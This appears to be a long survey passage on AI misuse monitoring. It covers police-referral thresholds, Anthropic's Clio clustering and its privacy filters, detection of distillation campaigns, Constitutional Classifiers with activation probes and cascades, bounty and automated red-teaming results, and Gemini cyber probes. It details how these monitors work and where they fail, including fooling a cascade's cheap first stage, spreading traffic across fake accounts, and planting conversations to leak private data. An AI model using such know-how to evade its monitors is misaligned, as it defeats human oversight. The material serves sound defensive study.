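Solomon wanted companies to tell the police about credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). One argument for this is that the provider may be the only one who has seen the signs, while police can combine them with information the provider doesn't have, such as earlier complaints or access to guns. Another is that the shooting came eight months after the ban, so there may have been no imminent plan to find in June 2025. In that case, a strict test would have failed however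 carefully the reviewers applied it. But nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

The main argument against a lower threshold is that it would affect many harmless people. Many users discuss violence because they are writing fiction, following the news or angry, and very few of them will attack anyone, so even an accurate system would probably flag mostly harmless people. A visit from the police is also far more serious for an innocent person than a blocked reply. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warned that a duty to report more would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also thought the duty would be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and text messages.

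In an interview for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Many users objected even to the stricter policy. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports the angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that reviewers could pass threatening conversations to the police.

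Geist accepted that, in hindsight, a report to the police would have been better than a ban alone. He wanted companies to publish their criteria and yearly totals of what they disclose to the authorities, so that governments could judge whether the standards were too strict. OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is over two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline, so the figure doesn't show whether referrals rose after the new criteria. It also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to begin regular safety reports in early 2027.

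OpenAI is also adding measures that don't involve the police. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes a plan for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone seems fixated on violence. After several such conversations, OpenAI may pause the account. A mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken referral to the police, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence. It still has to recognise the same person if they continue on another account.

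## Finding coordinated abuse across many accounts with Clio

Most of the investigations described so far began with a flag or a tip about particular users. Some abuse produces neither, because it is spread across many accounts that each send a few ordinary requests. To find it, a provider has to look for similarities between accounts that nobody suspects yet. Anthropic does this with Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations" (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which sorts a large sample of conversations into groups by topic, so that an analyst can browse a few thousand groups instead of a million conversations.

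Researchers had already used similar methods on other kinds of text, but Clio was the first in-depth analysis of traffic to a major AI assistant. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that other providers have built comparable systems. Anthropic now calls its system Anthropic Insights.

### From conversations to clusters

Suppose 80 accounts each start three conversations with Claude, asking for a short, cheerful review of a travel kettle. One user wants it in the voice of a retired teacher, and another asks in French for a student's opinion. Any one of these 240 conversations could come from someone who just likes their kettle.

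Clio starts by extracting facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can count some of them, such as the number of turns. A model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) supplies others, such as the language or a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning the conversation is. The most useful facet for grouping is a summary of the user's request in one or two sentences. Anthropic instructs the model to write this summary in English, leave out names and be specific about anything harmful. All 240 summaries would therefore be close to "write a positive customer review of a travel kettle", whatever language or persona the user chose.

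A smaller model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Clio groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that looks for the k central points that make this total as small as possible:

total = Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and μ_c(i) is the centre of the cluster it belongs to. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its cluster's embeddings, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

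If each embedding had only two numbers, the centre of the kettle review cluster might be (0.8, 0.2) and the centre of a cluster about Python programming (0.2, 0.8). A new request at (0.8, 0.1) has a squared distance of 0.01 from the first centre and 0.85 from the second, so it joins the kettle review cluster.

Next, a larger model names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, which helps it pick out what is distinctive. Because a run can produce thousands of clusters, Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. It has Claude propose broader categories for neighbourhoods of about 40 similar clusters, merge the duplicates, assign each cluster to the best category and rename the categories to fit their contents. It repeats this until the top level is small enough to browse. For example, to go from 1,000 clusters to 10 in three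 levels, it aims for about 100 at the middle level. An analyst could then go from "marketing content" to "product reviews" to the kettle cluster.

The kettle cluster looks odd because people used so many accounts to request praise for the same kind of product. The summaries leave out brand names, so an investigator would have to open some of the conversations to learn that they all mention the same brand. Account records might then show that 75 of the 80 accounts were opened in the same week. A class assignment could explain the similar requests, but it probably wouldn't also explain the new accounts and the single brand.

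Whether this cluster appears depends on k, the number of clusters. If Clio sorts 500,000 conversations into 5,000 clusters, the average cluster has 100 conversations, and the 240 kettle reviews could easily form their own. With 500 clusters, the average is 1,000, and the reviews would probably end up in a general cluster of product reviews. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help abusers work out how much they can send without standing out.

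Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, nearly all of it for the first step.

### Two versions with different privacy filters

Clio has four privacy filters. The model that summarises conversations leaves out identifying details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The model that describes the remaining clusters is also instructed to omit private information. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its analysts see only what passes all four filters.

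The version of Clio that looks for abuse has no minimum cluster size and no final check, and Anthropic can link its results to individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. Adding the missing protections would defeat the purpose of this version, because a cluster from only a few accounts may be what investigators want to find, and they can't ban accounts they can't identify. Because of these differences, Anthropic's published privacy tests apply only to the research version.

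### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, in 15 languages. Researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics, prompts and replies within them. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each finished cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

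Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which affected both the artificial conversations and Clio's handling of them. Some of the 18 categories also overlapped.

The harmful set is a more relevant test of searching for abuse, but its categories still averaged about 1,000 conversations each. The test shows that Clio can recover broad topics, but not how often it would separate a small network like the kettle reviewers from honest users with similar requests.

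People also checked individual steps of Clio on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Among the summaries of conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, they judged 98% accurate. The most common error was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. When this happened, the model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which matter most for monitoring.

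For the privacy audit, a model rated text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody) at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as private. After the first summary, this fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The rating model was right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 difficult examples.

Finding no leaks is more reassuring when the sample is larger, but the paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in the text and 25,000 in a table. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes when it estimates costs, 5,000 conversations would give only 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. With 25,000 conversations, there would be 250 descriptions and the limit would be about 1.2%.

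### Abuse that single conversations did not reveal

Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Investigators looked at the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter post about the system, dates the discovery to late September 2024.

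In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude.

Simpler tools that search for matching text would have missed several of these attempts, because the wording varied while the meaning stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say how large the networks were or how long they had been running, so it is unclear how early Clio caught them. Authorised staff review the conversations before Anthropic bans anyone, because a cluster can include innocent people who happened to ask for something similar.

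In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used Clio to look for problems it hadn't anticipated. It had Claude select conversations that were even loosely related to American politics, then ran Clio on them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, do some manual review and remove accounts. Most of those accounts were removed for producing ordinary campaign material, which Anthropic prohibits.

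### Errors in existing classifiers

Clusters can also reveal where other monitors go wrong. For a sample of 500,000 conversations, Anthropic compared each cluster's average concern rating with the share of its conversations that existing classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). The clusters where they disagreed were useful for finding the classifiers' mistakes.

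Some clusters had many flags but low concern ratings, which suggested false alarms. The classifiers had flagged people asking for advice on their CVs, probably because a CV is full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also flagged programming questions about security and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Other clusters had high concern ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when users asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an extremely violent and sexual novel, and only 31% in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

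Correcting a classifier is much easier when its mistakes are grouped like this than when someone has to find them one at a time. But the concern rating also comes from a model. Its ranking of 200 conversations had a correlation of 0.84 with that of human reviewers, which is good, but the rating may still be wrong in some cases where the classifier is right. If both make the same mistake, the cluster looks normal.

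Clio does little to catch someone who acts alone. If a person asks just once for help with a poison, Clio has no similar conversations to group the request with, so it ends up among ordinary chemistry questions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that any particular kind of abuse is absent. To catch rare and dangerous requests, a provider needs monitors that check each exchange.

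### Attempts to copy a model

Copying a model, by contrast, takes a great many exchanges. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Google and Anthropic forbid others from distilling their models without permission.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that distillation usually poses no risk to ordinary users and mainly threatens the companies that develop models. Anthropic sees a wider danger, because a distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges have little to do with biology or hacking. Both companies also have a commercial reason to stop distillation.

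Google's report, published on 12 February 2026, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign "in real time" and protected the reasoning, but the report doesn't give the number of prompts sent before then.

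Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look strange for a busy programmer. The prompts could look ordinary too, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

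The accounts linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic used metadata, the technical information attached to each request, to identify individual researchers at DeepSeek. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff there. Moonshot used a mixture of account types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

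Anthropic describes classifiers for distillation, a system that recognises characteristic patterns of behaviour, and tools that look for coordination between accounts, but it doesn't say that Clio found these campaigns. Like Clio, these methods rely on evidence in the combined traffic.

MiniMax's campaign accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic therefore saw MiniMax respond to the release of a new Claude model by moving nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

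In September 2026, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

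These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one by one.

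Some of Moonshot's traffic was much harder to recognise from its content. Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. The customers had written these requests for their own purposes, so a search for repetitive prompts would have found little. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Those exchanges may have looked like normal use when they took place.

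Anthropic doesn't report how long each of these campaigns ran before detection. The bans evidently came too late to keep useful data from Alibaba, which Anthropic says used the exchanges to help train three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic also found in its own research that far-reaching gains require less data than this, so a monitor that needs millions of exchanges to confirm a campaign is too slow.

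For this reason, providers also try to make their models' answers less useful for training a copy. Google's defences can make the copy perform worse. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. After Anthropic's safeguards hampered Zhipu's attempt to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought the protections were weaker.

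In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe the same behaviour on a larger scale. They warn that Chinese AI companies deliberately spread their traffic over several providers and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. The companies also test the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. This testing could weaken defences like Google's. In *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, published on 3 December 2026, Faisal (2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information. The site's unnamed sources said that Chinese companies had turned to Gemini 4 after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences, and that Google had noticed the unusual demand and was banning accounts.

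### The privacy objection

Clio processes the conversations of a very large number of innocent people to find a few networks of abusers. People tell AI models about their health, work and relationships, and many would not expect the company to sort these conversations by topic. The election search alone covered anyone who had discussed American politics.

Anthropic acknowledges that some users may find Clio invasive. It replies that the research version shows analysts only general patterns, and that strict rules limit who can use the safety version. Clio also reduces the need for employees to read conversations, and correcting false alarms reduces interference with innocent users. Anthropic published the method partly so that people would know about it. It also consulted civil liberties experts, whose concerns included government access to the data.

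This is a good answer for someone who mainly worries about a stranger reading their conversations. The alternative to Clio is probably more manual review, or less knowledge of how people misuse the model. The answer is less convincing for someone who objects to the company being able to search everyone's conversations. The safety version of Clio is designed so that results can be traced back to users, who therefore rely on Anthropic to follow its own access rules.

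The distillation cases also raise a problem of consent. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers could hardly have consented to Anthropic's monitoring, because they didn't know that their requests were going to Claude. Yet Anthropic's investigators learned what some of them were working on, including an engineer whose requests revealed passwords and internal code from several Chinese companies.

Even the research version may protect people less well than the 2024 audit suggested. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers by planting conversations in the data. An attacker who knew a target's age, sex and one symptom tried to learn the person's illness from Clio's published descriptions. This worked for up to 65% of the artificial medical conversations they targeted, and the answers were almost always correct. Clio's final privacy check failed to catch major leaks.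 Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the copy processed 100,000 at once, and an attack on the real system might require planting millions of conversations.

Anthropic accepted that such attacks pose a risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it described a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, and an external audit that had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues objected that the audit hadn't considered outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published results. The distillation campaigns show that a determined organisation can send millions of conversations through fake accounts, although few would do so to learn one person's diagnosis.

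*CanaryBench* (2026), one of several follow-ups to Clio, is a stress test for leaks in cluster descriptions. *Urania* (2025) and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) offer a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which adds measured randomness so that the published result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. This could make the research version safer, but it can't protect users in the safety version, where investigators need to know which accounts to ban.

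## Anthropic's two-stage classifiers for weapons-related requests

In February 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers to block the rare, dangerous requests that Clio can miss. One model checked prompts and another checked replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other models generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution" of written rules. Under these rules, Claude should help with chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that international law restricts most tightly.

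Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a bounty programme that paid people to break the safeguards, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a field. But the classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by about 23%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 38,000 refusals a day, presumably nearly all for innocent people. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused far more. The claim in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the milder version was about as robust is based on artificial tests.

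*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system. The new system introduces a classifier that reads the reply together with its prompt, a cascade, and a probe on the model's activations.

### Reading the reply together with its prompt

Classifying prompts and replies separately had left gaps that testers learned to exploit. Their methods usually made the model less capable, but not always by much. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. An attacker might find a method that reduces capability less.

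An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It scores the prompt alone first, then scores the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt always included. The system stores its work on the prompt so it doesn't reprocess the prompt for each batch. Anthropic used its existing prompt classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the reply as well, without training anything new.

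The reply classifier that this replaced had been a smaller model, so the change raised the cost of monitoring by half.

### A cheap monitor in front of an expensive one

To reduce costs, Anthropic put a model about a third as expensive in front of the exchange classifier, which then checked only the traffic the first model flagged. A false alarm from the first model only leads to a second check, so Anthropic set that model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from its own tests. At that threshold, about 10% of all traffic went to the second stage.

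The cost of such a cascade is

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total. If c₂ is 1, the first cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43, which is less than half the cost of running the second stage on every exchange. Anthropic also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient, and the total cost came to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

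Because the first stage ran on every exchange, it used about 77% of the remaining compute. Sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would therefore have saved little, so Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### Anthropic's 2025 study of cheap monitors

In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested monitors that reuse the calculations of the model they guard. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which were requests for help with biological weapons.

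One approach was to copy the guarded model's last layer and retrain the copy to recognise harmful prompts. This worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses a quarter as much computation as the guarded model. A linear probe that kept a running average of its token scores worked about as well as a classifier that uses 2% as much, and the probe needed almost no computation. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier in the study, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text.

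Using either the running-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Sometimes the cascade did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The researchers think the two stages made different mistakes, so the first removed some false alarms that the second would have raised.

However, nobody had attacked these monitors directly. The test included real jailbreak attempts, but people had written them against other Claude models without knowing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warned that a cascade may create a new weakness. If an attacker can get the first stage, which uses less compute, to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the stronger second stage never receives it.

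### How the new probe learns

The probe in the 2026 system is linear and uses the activations from all of the model's layers at once. Its score for token t, before the sigmoid, is zₜ = w·xₜ + b. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

Two changes to the training matter most. The first is to average the raw scores over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁), where m = M

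Anthropic averaged scores over M = 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words. Averaging prevents a single odd token from getting a whole exchange flagged. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4 each. Without averaging, the probe would give that token a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. A harmful passage should score high for many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. Much longer windows made the probe worse.

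When the probe is in use, it instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. The system then stores only one number between tokens, rather than the last 16.

The second change concerns the labels. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the exchange is complete. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, after which one gives instructions for making a weapon and the other gives safety advice. Ordinary training would push the probe to call the opening harmful in the first exchange and harmless in the second, so the probe would settle on a 50% probability that the opening is harmful.

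Anthropic avoids this with a softmax-weighted loss. A loss is the total penalty for wrong predictions, which training tries to make small:

loss = Σₜ aₜ · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ))

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Both sums start at the first token with a full window. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty at one token. It equals −ln(p) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the probe's probability of harm. The weights aₜ sum to 1 and are largest where the averaged score is highest. The number τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those tokens, and Anthropic set it to 1.

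For example, the probe might score the three positions of a short harmful exchange −4, −4 and 3. These scores are correct, because the first two positions are harmless and the last is harmful. If all three counted equally, the average penalty would be about 2.7, nearly all of it from the first two. Training would then raise those two scores and make the probe less accurate. With the softmax weights, the first two positions together make up less than 0.2% of the total weight. The penalty is only about 0.06, so training changes the probe very little.

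If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the final score of 3 would be a mistake. It would get almost all of the weight and a penalty of about 3, so training would lower it sharply. This suits a monitor that can block a reply partway through, because one confident mistake is enough to cut off an innocent user.

### The final system

The probe runs on every exchange while the model is writing. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

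z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. The probe alone would have given 88%. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only if its score is fairly strong.

Anthropic used the probe's score alongside the classifier's once an exchange reached the classifier, because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two text classifiers, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

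Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the monitor runs on live traffic but its decisions have no effect on users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

The escalation rate also accounts for most of the saving. With c₁ close to zero and f = 0.055, the cost formula gives about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction, and a fortyfold reduction from the exchange classifier running alone, the most expensive of the four systems. The reduction from the older pair of classifiers is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

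### Results of the red-teaming

Anthropic tested each design by paying people to attack it, with rewards of up to $35,000. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
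|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates from its logs that participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. They had found four such jailbreaks against the old pair of classifiers, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

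Part of the drop from 13 vulnerabilities to one reflects the number of queries, since the old pair faced more than three times as many. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system is probably stronger, but these counts are too small to show by how much.

The contests also differed. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, gave participants practice questions with marking criteria, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, so the later systems may be better than they look in the table. The guarded models differed too, although Anthropic thinks the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them.

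Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from the old pair's original rate of 0.38% to the final system's 0.05%. The table lists the old pair at 0.073% because Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison. Compared with the rebuilt version, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

Some attackers are more capable than the bounty hunters, none of whom found a jailbreak for the first cascade that answered all eight questions in full. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. They thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but report no separate expert result for the final one.

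Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a range of weaknesses that the government testers had previously found in the company's classifiers, some before deployment and others after. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

### What a low flag rate leaves open

The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged in the shadow deployment, although Anthropic describes it in its summary as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Some of those flags may have been correct. Even if all of them were wrong, the system would have interrupted only one exchange in 2,000, so the figure is good evidence that false alarms were rare.

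A low flag rate is no evidence about recall, the share of harmful requests that a system catches. A monitor that had stopped working would have an even lower rate. Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges in a day are attempts to get help with a weapon. A system that flags 0.05% of exchanges raises 5,000 flags, and that total would be almost the same whether it caught 90 of the 100 attempts or only ten.

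Red-teaming comes closer to measuring recall, but it measures how often testers get past the system, not how many real attempts the system misses. For a better estimate, reviewers would need to check a random sample of the exchanges that the probe cleared. Because so few of these are harmful, the sample would have to be enormous. Reviewers could instead concentrate on exchanges just below the threshold or on accounts that already looked suspicious, but this would find only some of the misses and not give their total.

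Real cases can't show how often disguised requests get past the classifiers. In the chikungunya case of May 2026, for example, a biology classifier stopped every exchange, but nobody knows how many similar requests were disguised well enough to succeed.

A flag rate also covers only traffic that the classifiers check. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The accompanying logging was off too, which makes it harder to check whether anyone misused the gap. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than the number suggests. Still, a better probe would not have helped. Anthropic's researchers had seen a milder form of this problem in their own tests, where ordinary software bugs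 sometimes worked as jailbreaks.

### Automated attacks on later classifiers

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It was concerned that a state could assign a large team to breaking the safeguards, an effort that a bounty programme can't imitate. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

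It did so with Anvil, which it described more fully in November. Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel, and each tries to get past the safeguards, adjusting its approach based on the replies. Anthropic gave it the eight questions from its recent biology bounties and three generations of production classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that Anvil beat the best human result in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had been open for weeks or months.

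The human results were more modest. In one bounty, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). They found weaker jailbreaks for three others. Anvil's three candidates for universal jailbreaks also did better than the two best from people.

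This weakens the January result. The classifiers that Anvil attacked may not include the exact system in the paper, but the evidence for that system was also that people had spent many hours attacking it with little success. Anvil's attacks show that classifiers with such a record can still have serious weaknesses that a faster attacker finds in two days. Human testers still contributed, since 18 of the 54 types into which Anthropic sorted the attacks came only from them, while six came only from Anvil.

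A malicious user could not easily do the same with Claude. When Anthropic left the safeguards on for the attacking copies, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions, mostly at the first request. Anvil also seems to have tools for examining the classifiers' scores, which outsiders can't see. But an attacker could use an open-weight model with no safeguards, and Anthropic found that Anvil generally succeeds more often with a stronger model. Anthropic's advantage over such attackers will therefore probably shrink as open models improve.

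Anvil's attacks on Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards show that a classifier can be useful even when it fails to stop an attack. Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that outside experts had also been given, in at most three and a half hours. However, it needed up to 28 times as many messages as it did without the safeguards. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages without them and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. More than 84% of the sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find wording that the classifier would accept. This behavior is conspicuous, so a monitor that follows the whole session has a good chance of noticing it before the task is finished.

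Anthropic also used Anvil to improve the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning from people who want to copy the model, and measured how often attempts in real traffic succeeded. As the defences improved, the success rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic was making other changes at the same time. A success rate is much closer to a measure of missed cases than a flag rate is, but the January paper has no equivalent for weapons. An equivalent would be harder to produce, because real attempts to build a weapon are far rarer, and the rate can include only the attempts that Anthropic recognises.

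## Google's activation probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini

Far more people have an honest reason to ask about breaking into computers than to ask for detailed help with a chemical weapon, so a monitor for cyberattacks has to distinguish harmful requests from many more innocent ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2026, describes their attempts to do this with activation probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

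An attacker and a defender may send almost the same prompt. Someone who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software may be studying history, a programmer may ask where code is vulnerable in order to fix it, and students on security training sites practise real techniques. Kramár and colleagues call harmless prompts that look like attacks "hard negatives". Attack requests also share some features with ordinary programming questions, which are much more common, so a probe that reacted to any code involving passwords and networks would constantly interrupt programmers.

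### From token scores to a decision

A probe can score every token, but the provider needs one decision for the whole prompt. The simplest way to get it is to average:

mean linear score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, and w is again the list of learned weights. Google takes the activations xⱼ from a layer halfway through the model.

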